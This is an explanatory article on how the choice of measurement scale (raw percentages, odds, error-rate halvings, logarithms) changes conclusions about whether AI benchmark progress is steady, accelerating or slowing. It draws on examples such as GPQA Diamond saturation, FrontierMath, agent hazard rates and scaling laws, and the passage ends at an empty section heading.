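# Choosing scales for measuring the rate of AI benchmark progress

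## What a claim about the speed of progress needs from its scale

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is most often the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Most new models set no record, so people who study progress tend to follow the frontier, which is the best score that any model has achieved up to a given date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the frontier for 14 benchmarks and 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The frontier can stay flat but never fall, and between 2020 and 2025 it rose on every major benchmark in that collection.

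Few people dispute the direction of AI progress, but they do argue about its speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used data from September 2026 to measure the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to scores from many benchmarks. It reported that the frontier had advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and models without this feature had advanced at 6 points a year. Progress was therefore steady, but faster than before. Two months later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued that the length of the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts predict. Safety rules can also depend on such claims. For example, one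 threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is a model that makes AI progress "at least five times faster than trend" for at least three months.

Progress is steady if the frontier gains the same amount each year, accelerating if the yearly gain grows, and slowing if it shrinks. Each of these claims compares an earlier gain lower on the scale with a later gain higher up, so each assumes that a step of a given size means the same thing in both places.

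### A worked example

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in five successive years are 40, 60, 80, 90 and 95 percent. These numbers are invented, but scores on many real benchmarks also end up crowded near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks had reached saturation, where scores no longer separate the models well.

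| Year | Best score | Gain in percentage points | Odds of a correct answer | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | 0.67 | |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 80% | 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 95% | 5 | 19 | 10 |

The yearly gains are 20, 20, 10 and 5 percentage points, and most people who saw that plot would say progress had slowed. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 80 percent gives odds of 4. The yearly gain in odds triples at first and then doubles each year, and the same people would say progress was speeding up.

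Both columns are accurate. Someone who earns a fixed sum for each correct answer gained little from the last year, which brought only five more correct answers per hundred. Someone who has to find and repair every mistake now gets 19 good answers for each bad one, up from nine a year earlier. The two will disagree about whether the year's progress was large, even if both describe it accurately.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

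The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought that they were really quarrelling over the word "measurement". He proposed to sort scales by what one can do to the numbers without spoiling them for their purpose. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three types:

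- An ordinal scale gives order and nothing else. The standard example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 to 10. Any increasing transformation, meaning a re-expression that keeps the order but may change the distances, yields a scale that is just as good.
- On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the familiar case. The only harmless changes are those of the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive: a new unit and a new zero.
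- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so that "twice as much" has a meaning. Seconds and kelvins are examples, and the only harmless change is to multiply every value by the same positive number.

Temperature shows how the type of scale limits which comparisons are meaningful. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. In Fahrenheit the two readings are 140 and 86, and in kelvins they are 333 and 303, so the higher is only about a tenth above the lower. Ratios between temperature differences, however, are the same on all three scales. If a room warms from 10°C to 20°C in one hour and to 40°C in the next, the second rise is twice the first in both Celsius and Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 104 degrees). Under the general test in *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, a statement about measured things is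 meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, on every scale that would have served equally well.

Benchmark scores are awkward to place, because they count one thing and stand for another. As a count of correct answers, a percentage is on a ratio scale, and 80 percent really is twice as many correct answers as 40 percent. As a measure of how good a model is at mathematics or programming, it comes with no such guarantee. Stevens offered a quick check: if a scale still does its job after someone squares all the values, "it is not even an interval scale". A leaderboard passes through this unharmed, since squaring every score leaves every model in its place. A chart of yearly gains does not. Stevens himself later put raw scores among the ordinal scales, next to street numbers, in a table of 1959 that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces. (Whether capability has equal steps at all, for some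 better scale to capture, is a further question.)

Statisticians have never all accepted this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), complained that people who apply it ignore both the early criticisms and several decades of work in data analysis. Stevens, despite his strict reputation, conceded that researchers often get useful results by averaging ordinal data, and he saw no good reason to ban the practice. This dispute is mostly about which statistics researchers may compute, and it doesn't change how a change of scale mathematically affects a trend.

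### What a change of scale does to a trend

Let *s*(*t*) be the frontier score at time *t*, and let *g* be a smooth increasing transformation, so that the re-expressed score is *y*(*t*) = *g*(*s*(*t*)). The chain rule of calculus gives its speed and its acceleration:

*y*′ = *g*′(*s*) · *s*′

*y*″ = *g*″(*s*) · (*s*′)² + *g*′(*s*) · *s*″

Because *g* is increasing, *g*′ is positive and *y*′ always has the same sign as *s*′, so a frontier that rises on one scale rises on all of them. The sign of the acceleration, however, can depend on the scale. The first term of *y*″ comes from the curvature of *g* and appears whenever the frontier is moving. The second term is the original acceleration multiplied by a positive number. If the two terms have opposite signs and the first is larger in magnitude, a series that slows on one scale accelerates on the other.

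That is what happened in the table. For odds, *g*(*s*) = *s*/(1 − *s*), so *g*′ = 1/(1 − *s*)² and *g*″ = 2/(1 − *s*)³. Take year 4, where *s* is 0.9. The average speed over the years on either side is 0.075 a year, and the yearly gain has dropped by 0.05, from 0.10 to 0.05. The first term is 2,000 × 0.075², or 11.25. The second is 100 × (−0.05), or −5. The sum is about +6, so in odds the series accelerates. (The table itself gives +5, the rise in the yearly gain from 5 to 10; the formula is for smooth curves, and five yearly points only approximate one.)

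A series that is perfectly straight on one scale is even easier to curve by changing the scale. Because *s*″ is zero, the second term vanishes, and the acceleration on the new scale has the same sign as *g*″.

An increasing transformation can also turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line. One such transformation replaces each score with the date on which the frontier reached it. In the example, 40 percent becomes 1, 60 becomes 2, 80 becomes 3, 90 becomes 4 and 95 becomes 5, and any increasing curve can fill the gaps. On this scale the frontier gains exactly one unit a year, because the scale measures calendar time. A second transformation can then produce any other rising shape. The only feature that no transformation can remove is a pause, since a frontier that stood still for six months will be flat over those months on every scale.

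A straight line proves little when someone has shaped the scale to produce it. It counts for more when the transformation is simple and has nothing to adjust. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses, among other measures, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this length to put progress on an approximately linear scale. A logarithm could have failed to straighten the series, so the roughly straight result is real evidence that task lengths have grown roughly exponentially. Such growth is steady on the logarithmic scale but accelerates when measured in minutes.

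### Which claims survive

Changing the unit and the zero of a scale does not affect any of this. If *y* = *as* + *b*, then *y*′ = *as*′ and *y*″ = *as*″, so the curve keeps its shape and the ratio of two slopes does not change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which predates the September 2026 analysis, fitted two straight segments to the ECI frontier. It found a rise of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it, which makes the later slope 1.85 times the earlier one. Dividing the whole index by ten or adding a thousand to it would leave that ratio at 1.85.

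A non-linear transformation *g* of the score multiplies the ratio of the slopes at two dates by *g*′(*s*₂)/*g*′(*s*₁), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores at those dates. This factor can be any positive number. In the invented series, the last yearly gain is a quarter of the first in percentage points but twelve times the first in odds.

Common claims about progress can therefore be sorted by the weakest type of scale that supports them.

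| Claim | Weakest scale that supports it |
|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B | Ordinal |
| The frontier passed 80 percent in May | Ordinal |
| The frontier has not moved since May | Ordinal |
| This year's gain was twice last year's | Interval |
| Progress is steady, accelerating or slowing | Interval |
| Progress is five times faster than trend | Interval |
| The new model is twice as capable as the old one | Ratio |
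| Capability grows by half every year | Ratio |

Ordinal claims stay true under any increasing transformation of the scale. The 80 percent threshold becomes 4 in odds, but the frontier still passed it in May. The time between two such crossings also stays the same, which is part of the appeal of comparisons in months. Claims about speed, however, depend on more than the order of scores.

Even a ranking can change with the scale if it is based on an average. Stevens noted that an item at the median stays there under any increasing transformation, while an item at the mean stays there only under a change of unit and zero. Suppose model A scores 50 and 90 percent on two benchmarks, and model B scores 72 percent on both. Model B leads on average percentage, 72 to 70. In odds, model A's scores are 1 and 9 and model B's are both about 2.6, so model A leads on average, 5 to about 2.6. "A scores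 higher than B" is therefore an ordinal claim when it refers to one benchmark, but not when it refers to an average across several.

Some claims about speed can be useful without a perfect interval scale. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, a philosophical paper, argues that dividing scales into ordinal and interval is too blunt to be a satisfactory guide. For trends that seems right, because people often know something about how badly a scale might distort distances. The formula for slopes shows how to use such knowledge. If progress was really steady despite the ECI's ratio of 1.85, a point gained after April 2024 would have to represent, on average, only 54 percent as much progress as a point gained before it. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and at 1.3 the figure would be 77 percent, a much milder distortion. Anyone confident that the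 index is less distorted than that can accept the acceleration without believing that its units are exactly equal.

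## Raw percentages: floors, ceilings and the mix of questions

Most charts of AI progress plot the raw percentage of correct answers. Over time, that percentage tends to follow an S-curve, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The curve can take this shape even when ability grows by the same amount every year, so flattening near the top doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress has slowed.

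Suppose that every question has a difficulty, and that a model answers it correctly as soon as its ability reaches that level. Accuracy is then the share of questions whose difficulty is no higher than the model's ability. Statisticians call this running total the cumulative distribution function of the difficulties, written *F*. If *a*(*t*) is the ability of the best model at time *t*, the frontier score and its speed are

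*s*(*t*) = *F*(*a*(*t*))

*s*′(*t*) = *f*(*a*(*t*)) · *a*′(*t*)

where *f* is the density of questions at that difficulty. *F* has the same role here as the transformation *g* in the previous section, except that nobody picked it as a scale. It is a by-product of the designers' choice of questions. When ability grows steadily, the score speeds up as models reach levels with more questions and slows down as the questions thin out. A test with a few easy questions, many middling ones and a few hard ones therefore produces an S-curve.

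### Two tests of the same skill

Imagine two tests of one skill, each with 100 questions rated from 0 to 100 for difficulty. The even test has 20 questions in each fifth of the scale. The bunched test has 5, 15, 60, 15 and 5 questions in those fifths. The best model's ability rises by 20 points on the same scale every year.

| Year | Ability | Even test | Gain | Bunched test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
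| 1 | 20 | 20% | | 5% | |
| 2 | 40 | 40% | 20 | 20% | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 60% | 20 | 80% | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 80% | 20 | 95% | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 5 |

Progress on the even test is steady. Someone who saw only the bunched test would report a breakthrough in year 3 and a stall by year 5.

In practice, evaluators see the scores but not the ability column. The example's scores of 40, 60, 80, 90 and 95 percent are consistent with steady growth in ability if the first year's model can answer 40 of the 100 questions, the next four equal steps of ability add 20, 20, 10 and 5 more, and the last five are harder still. If the questions above the first year's level were evenly spread in difficulty, the same scores would mean that growth in ability had slowed.

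Real benchmarks differ in how much their questions vary in difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one benchmark whose questions are nearly equal in difficulty, while those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, range smoothly from easy to hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, assumes that accuracy rises roughly in line with capability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard. The slope of that rise is set separately for each benchmark and depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies.

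The assumption that models solve questions in order of difficulty is only roughly true. It holds fairly well for competition mathematics. When GPT-5 had the top score of 69 percent on problems that Epoch AI rates at difficulty 6, several models already scored above 95 percent at every level from 2 to 5. The assumption is a poor fit for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, put each question 20 times to six Qwen3 models of increasing strength. Stronger models did worse than weaker ones, by more than chance would explain, on 8 percent of the questions in the mathematics benchmark MATH and 56 percent of those in GPQA. A higher score on a benchmark like GPQA still suggests a better model, but it doesn't mean that the model can now solve the questions up to a particular level of difficulty.

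The score stops tracking ability when a model is too weak or too strong for every question on the test. Two models can both score zero (or the chance level on a multiple-choice test) even if one is much closer to solving the easiest question. Similarly, two models can both get full marks when one is more capable. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, represent this by assuming that a question separates models best when its difficulty equals the frontier's capability, and less well the further its difficulty is above or below that level. As the frontier rises, fewer questions on a fixed test provide any information about it.

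### Vaintrob's argument about units

Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argued in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no meaningful units. A typical benchmark is an assortment of tasks with a rule for adding up the results, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

Her main illustration is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of about 300 very hard mathematics problems, sorted into tiers. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but even this is uncertain, because one model might solve 40 percent of the lower tiers and 20 percent of the hardest tier, while another solves 60 percent of the lower tiers and 5 percent of the hardest. A score of 50 percent does not mean that AI is halfway to automating mathematics, or that a model scoring 30 percent has three-fifths as much skill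 as one scoring 50 percent.

Sudden jumps are just as hard to interpret. A rise of 20 points means 60 more solved problems. Perhaps a new training method made the model much better at mathematics in general, or perhaps the 60 problems were similar and all needed one skill that the model had lacked. To find out, someone has to look at which problems the model solved. Vaintrob pointed out that they are then using the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a measuring instrument.

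*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the best score on a single run of FrontierMath was 29 percent. But over 32 attempts, GPT-5 solved 46 percent of the problems at least once, and all the models Epoch AI had tried had together solved 57 percent. A later model could therefore have nearly doubled the record without solving anything new, by doing reliably what earlier models did occasionally. Epoch AI would count that as improved reliability, and success on never-solved problems as a meaningful advance in capability, but both would raise the headline percentage in the same way. The problems do have some order of difficulty, since models solved more of those in the lower tiers, as one would expect.

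Percentages also depend on the exact set of questions. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the new version of the benchmark that Epoch AI released in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Because the questions changed, scores from the two versions should not be joined into one trend line.

Vaintrob still thinks that scores are useful for the ordinal claims of the previous section, which include ranking models loosely and tracking milestones such as the first model that can do a certain task. She rejects reading bumps as accelerations, extending trend lines, or talking of a "fraction of the way" to some goal, unless someone has first checked the units. She doubts that pooling many benchmarks would help much, because they overlap, and 20 that show the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones. One reader objected that people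 already judge each other by test percentages, and that employers sort applicants into jobs this way with some success. That is true, but sorting only requires the scores to put people in the right order.

Vaintrob says she doesn't know how distorted existing benchmarks are. She suspects the problem is serious, partly because different benchmarks rarely seem to jump or level off at the same time. If these jumps and plateaus came mainly from the models, they would probably coincide more often.

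### The flattening of GPQA Diamond

The 2026 essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, by contrast, treats the bend in a benchmark curve as evidence about AI. It replies to Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* (2026), which presents exponential curves for several benchmarks and reports "few signs of slowdown" until models approach the maximum score. One of these benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions from GPQA, on which experts with PhDs score 65 percent.

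In Mollick's chart, scores on GPQA Diamond rose from about 12 to about 94 percent. The essay objects that an exponential curve rises past 100 percent, which no score can do, and that Mollick's curve overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models. An S-shaped logistic curve would fit better, so the chart, taken at face value, is evidence for "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". The essay defends taking it at face value by arguing that if the measure is meaningful, its limit of 100 percent is too, and that otherwise there is no point in plotting it.

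The objections to the exponential curve are sound, but the dilemma is not. A thermometer that stops at 50°C gives perfectly meaningful readings below that point, and its limit reveals nothing about how hot the room can get. In the same way, 100 percent on GPQA Diamond means that a model has answered all the questions, and the yearly gain has to shrink as scores get there. It would shrink if ability were slowing, steady or accelerating, so the flattening alone cannot tell these apart. (Mollick's inference has the same weakness at the other end. The bunched test also curves upwards in its early years, although ability grows steadily.)

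GPQA Diamond now has almost no room left to measure progress. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3 percent, which leaves about seven questions. Differences between evaluators matter at this level. OpenAI reports 94.6 percent for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, while Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the same model at 95.2. Vals AI has also stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, so a frontier drawn from its results will stay flat even if newer models would score higher.

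A better test is to take two models that both score close to the ceiling on one benchmark and compare them on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* allows this comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
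| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering of software) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

The newer model gained only about three questions on GPQA Diamond but completed almost three times as many of the research tasks. It barely improved on LifeSciBench, where it had plenty of room to do so. A small gain near GPQA's ceiling was therefore compatible with big improvements in some areas and hardly any in others. OpenAI chose these benchmarks, and the results don't settle whether AI as a whole is speeding up, but they do show that a score near the ceiling is of little help in answering that question.

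The flattening does show that questions of this kind are no longer hard for AI. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, estimates that GPQA lasted about two years, from late 2023 until the winter of 2025. He says scores jumped around the release of o1, an early reasoning model, but still left room for improvement. He also considers a saturated benchmark useful because it identifies something AI can now do. The flattening doesn't mark a general limit, though. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" but reports that top models scored only about 40 percent at matching furniture parts to the steps of an IKEA manual.

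Because readers could object that GPQA Diamond has simply hit its ceiling, the essay also considers three other measures from Mollick's article. In GDPval, industry experts compare AI output on professional tasks with the work of experienced people. The latest gain, 12 points, was smaller than the earlier ones, but it brought the score to 83 percent, so a ceiling could again plausibly explain the slowdown. The chart also had only five data points. Artificial Analysis now compares models on the GDPval tasks using Elo ratings, which have no top score.

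The essay's best evidence is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. No model in the chart had reached 40 percent, so scores were still far from the ceiling. The essay found no sign of acceleration in nine scores, and a straight line seemed to fit about as well as an exponential. This undermines the claim that the score grew exponentially, but a straight line is not a slowdown either. Scores have kept rising since, and the top result on the text-only questions is 55.5 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*.

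The last measure, Pencil Puzzle Bench, looks much like the bunched test. Over several years, four models scored below 10 percent, then scores rose sharply within a month, and the next gain was smaller. This is another S-curve, as the essay says, but the puzzles may simply be close together in difficulty. The leading model also cost $8.08 per attempt and a much weaker one $0.28, so part of the improvement may come from spending more on each answer, which no change of scale can correct.

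### When percentages are good enough

An S-curve is nearly straight over a short span in the middle of its range. If it is logistic, its slope at a score *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A point gained at 30 or 70 percent takes about a fifth more ability than a point gained at 50 percent, which hardly matters for most purposes, but a point gained at 95 percent takes more than five times as much as one at 50. So if a benchmark score rises from 40 to 50 percent one year and from 50 to 60 the next, "steady" is a reasonable first description. A cluster of similar questions can still make that description misleading, as Vaintrob's 60 problems show, so it helps to check that the newly solved questions are of different kinds.

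Percentages are also fine when someone wants to know the share of tasks a model can complete. For a person who plans to use a model on problems like those in FrontierMath, Epoch AI recommends the single-run score, and that advice doesn't depend on any theory of mathematical ability. Similarly, a company that wants to automate its customer service can test a model on a random sample of past requests. If the requests are equally valuable, every extra point is worth the same to the company, and shrinking yearly gains are a real slowdown. This only works if the sample reflects the real mix of work. If a benchmark's designers picked tasks because they were hard for current models, the percentage applies only to that selection, and the company's own results could be quite different.

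## Error rates and their logarithm

A rise from 90 to 95 percent removes half of a model's mistakes. Relative error reduction measures progress in this way. If the error rate falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂, the reduction is

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) / *e*₁

On the logarithmic error scale, a model with error rate *e* has a value of −log₂ *e*. This value is zero for a model that is always wrong and rises by one each time the error rate halves.

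| Year | Error rate | Relative error reduction | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | | |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 1 |

Measured in halvings of the error rate, the first gain is the smallest and the other three are equal, so the slowdown seen in percentage points disappears. Switching scales in this way has changed people's minds. The writer Sarah Constantin, for example, changed hers about image recognition.

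### Long chains of steps

The usual argument for counting halvings concerns tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p* whatever happened before, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The model then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this to one half gives the length of chain that it completes half the time:

*n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*)

This comes to about 34 steps at 98 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. When errors are rare, −ln *p* is almost the same as the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the chain. In the worked example, the length would go from 3.1 steps in year 3 to 6.6 in year 4 and 13.5 in year 5.

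People often cite this arithmetic as a reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that progress can look slower than it is. If the chain length starts at one step and doubles every year, single-step accuracy goes from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96. The yearly gain shrinks from 21 points to 4, even though the model can finish tasks twice as long each year.

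They then tested how long models could keep up a very easy procedure. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, a model could fail only by making a mistake in carrying out the steps. They ran this on seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first.

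All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step, yet the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. A test of single steps would have missed most of that difference. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The formula failed because accuracy dropped as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as they planted more errors, so a model's own mistakes make new mistakes more likely. Much larger models largely overcame the effect of length but were still affected by earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason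 before answering were not affected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In another experiment, each model received all its words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, these lengths would imply an accuracy per step of 99.99 percent for GPT-5 and 99.81 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate would have to halve more than four times to match GPT-5's.

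These were the leading models of 2025. Adding up numbers is an artificial task. A model can in theory do the additions in parallel, and it gets no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success at the task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to more realistic work. METR had tested AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It had also estimated how long each task takes a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is called a constant hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies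 how long things last.

On this model, an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the 50 percent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The task length for 80 percent success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the length for 50 percent. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. METR also found that time horizons doubled every seven months. If Ord was right, the failure rate per minute halved every seven months, which is steady progress on a logarithmic error scale.

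The model fit humans less well. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20 percent. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes. Or each person may fail at a constant rate, and the curve bends because it mixes people of different ability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose parameter *k* is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The fitted *k* was clearly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

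But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task but high for some tasks and low for others. The agent fails many of the high-rate tasks at short lengths, and at long lengths nearly all its successes are on low-rate tasks. The overall curve therefore flattens as if the agent became more reliable as it worked through a task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

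Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two independent attempts at a task about as often as it completes a single task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, two successes should be rarer than that. Zhao found no evidence of this in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, two successes were more common for all five models with time horizons of at least 100 minutes, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. This result depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and it disappeared in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. It could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for humans.

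Benchmarks built from chains of subtasks test independence more directly, and their results conflict. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks that required software calls to online services. If success on each subtask were independent, the success rates on single subtasks would imply that models completed 41 percent of the 20-part chains, but they completed 74 percent. Part of the difference arises because the marking covered only the final subtask and the earlier results on which later ones depended. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that copes with the early subtasks in a chain tends to cope with the later ones.

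Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reported the opposite, that success falls faster with task length than it would if steps were independent. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 76 percent of short tasks and 22 percent of long ones. They predicted 33 percent for the long tasks by treating each as four short ones. But the short tasks took people up to 5 minutes and the long ones 30 to 120, so the long tasks were at least six times as long. A factor of six lowers the prediction to 19 percent, which the model slightly exceeded. Even with a factor of four, the four strongest models beat the prediction. DeepSeek V3, for instance, completed 84 percent of long tasks, against a predicted 75.

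*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead suggests that long tasks are difficult because they are more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and that success depends on whether the AI model can do that subtask rather than on completing a chain of them. This account fits METR's data about as well as the constant-rate model does. The post concedes that an AI model can also fail on an easier subtask, while the constant-rate model ignores recovery from small errors. Ord replied that he saw his own model as a first approximation for others to beat.

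Recovery from errors matters a great deal for the choice of scale. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a model in which how long an agent lasts depends mainly on how often it detects and repairs its errors. An agent could therefore double the length of its tasks without making fewer mistakes. Independent steps are best treated as a baseline assumption, and the formula can't reliably convert a benchmark score into a chain length, partly because a model that always fails the same 5 percent of questions may never fail at work that involves only the other 95 percent. Still, where one mistake can spoil a long task, a small improvement near the top of the percentage scale may be very valuable.

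### Power laws

A second reason to use logarithms comes from research on how AI models improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. The quantity that researchers usually track is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training material or similar text. Loss has often followed a power law. If error follows one as well, then

*e* = *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *A* and *α* are constants. Taking logarithms gives log *e* = log *A* − *α* log *C*, so every doubling of computing power brings the same number of halvings. If computing power also grows exponentially over time, the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line.

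*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in small models that read questions and write answers entirely as images. The error rate per step fell from 17.4 percent with 7.6 million parameters to 3.7 percent with 458 million. It halved 2.2 times as size grew 60-fold, or about 0.4 times per doubling of size. A power law fitted only to models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's error rate to within 2 percent.

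*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 17 billion parameters on 12 ordinary benchmarks. It found a power law in −ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy, after an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The chain formula uses the same quantity, which is close to the error rate when accuracy is high. The researchers fitted the law to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by nearly six on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

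Other results are less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how well loss predicts performance on specific tasks. A simple trend fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. Krajewski and colleagues also limit their claim to a fixed training recipe and mix of data. When they trained models on a general collection of web text, performance on code and mathematics fell towards chance.

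Even a good power law holds only over a limited range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes a plateau at the start, where a model can do little better than guessing, and a floor at the end, below which more data does not reduce the error. Researchers often add that floor to the formula. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), for example, writes benchmark error as *κC*^(−*β*) + *E*∞, where *E*∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power.

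The analyst can adjust the floor to fit the data, so a straight line is less convincing. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) warns that a fitted floor is not a measurement of the real one. In its tests, a formula with a floor predicted new data with a median error of 2.60 percent, compared with 2.57 percent for a different curve.

Power laws also relate error to the resources developers use, and they do not establish how valuable it is to halve the error rate. If the frontier's error rate halves every year while spending on training triples, the straight line on a log scale reflects steady improvement from rapidly growing spending. The frontier also includes models with different designs and training methods, so a power law found within one family of models may not hold across the whole frontier.

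### Where the scale misleads

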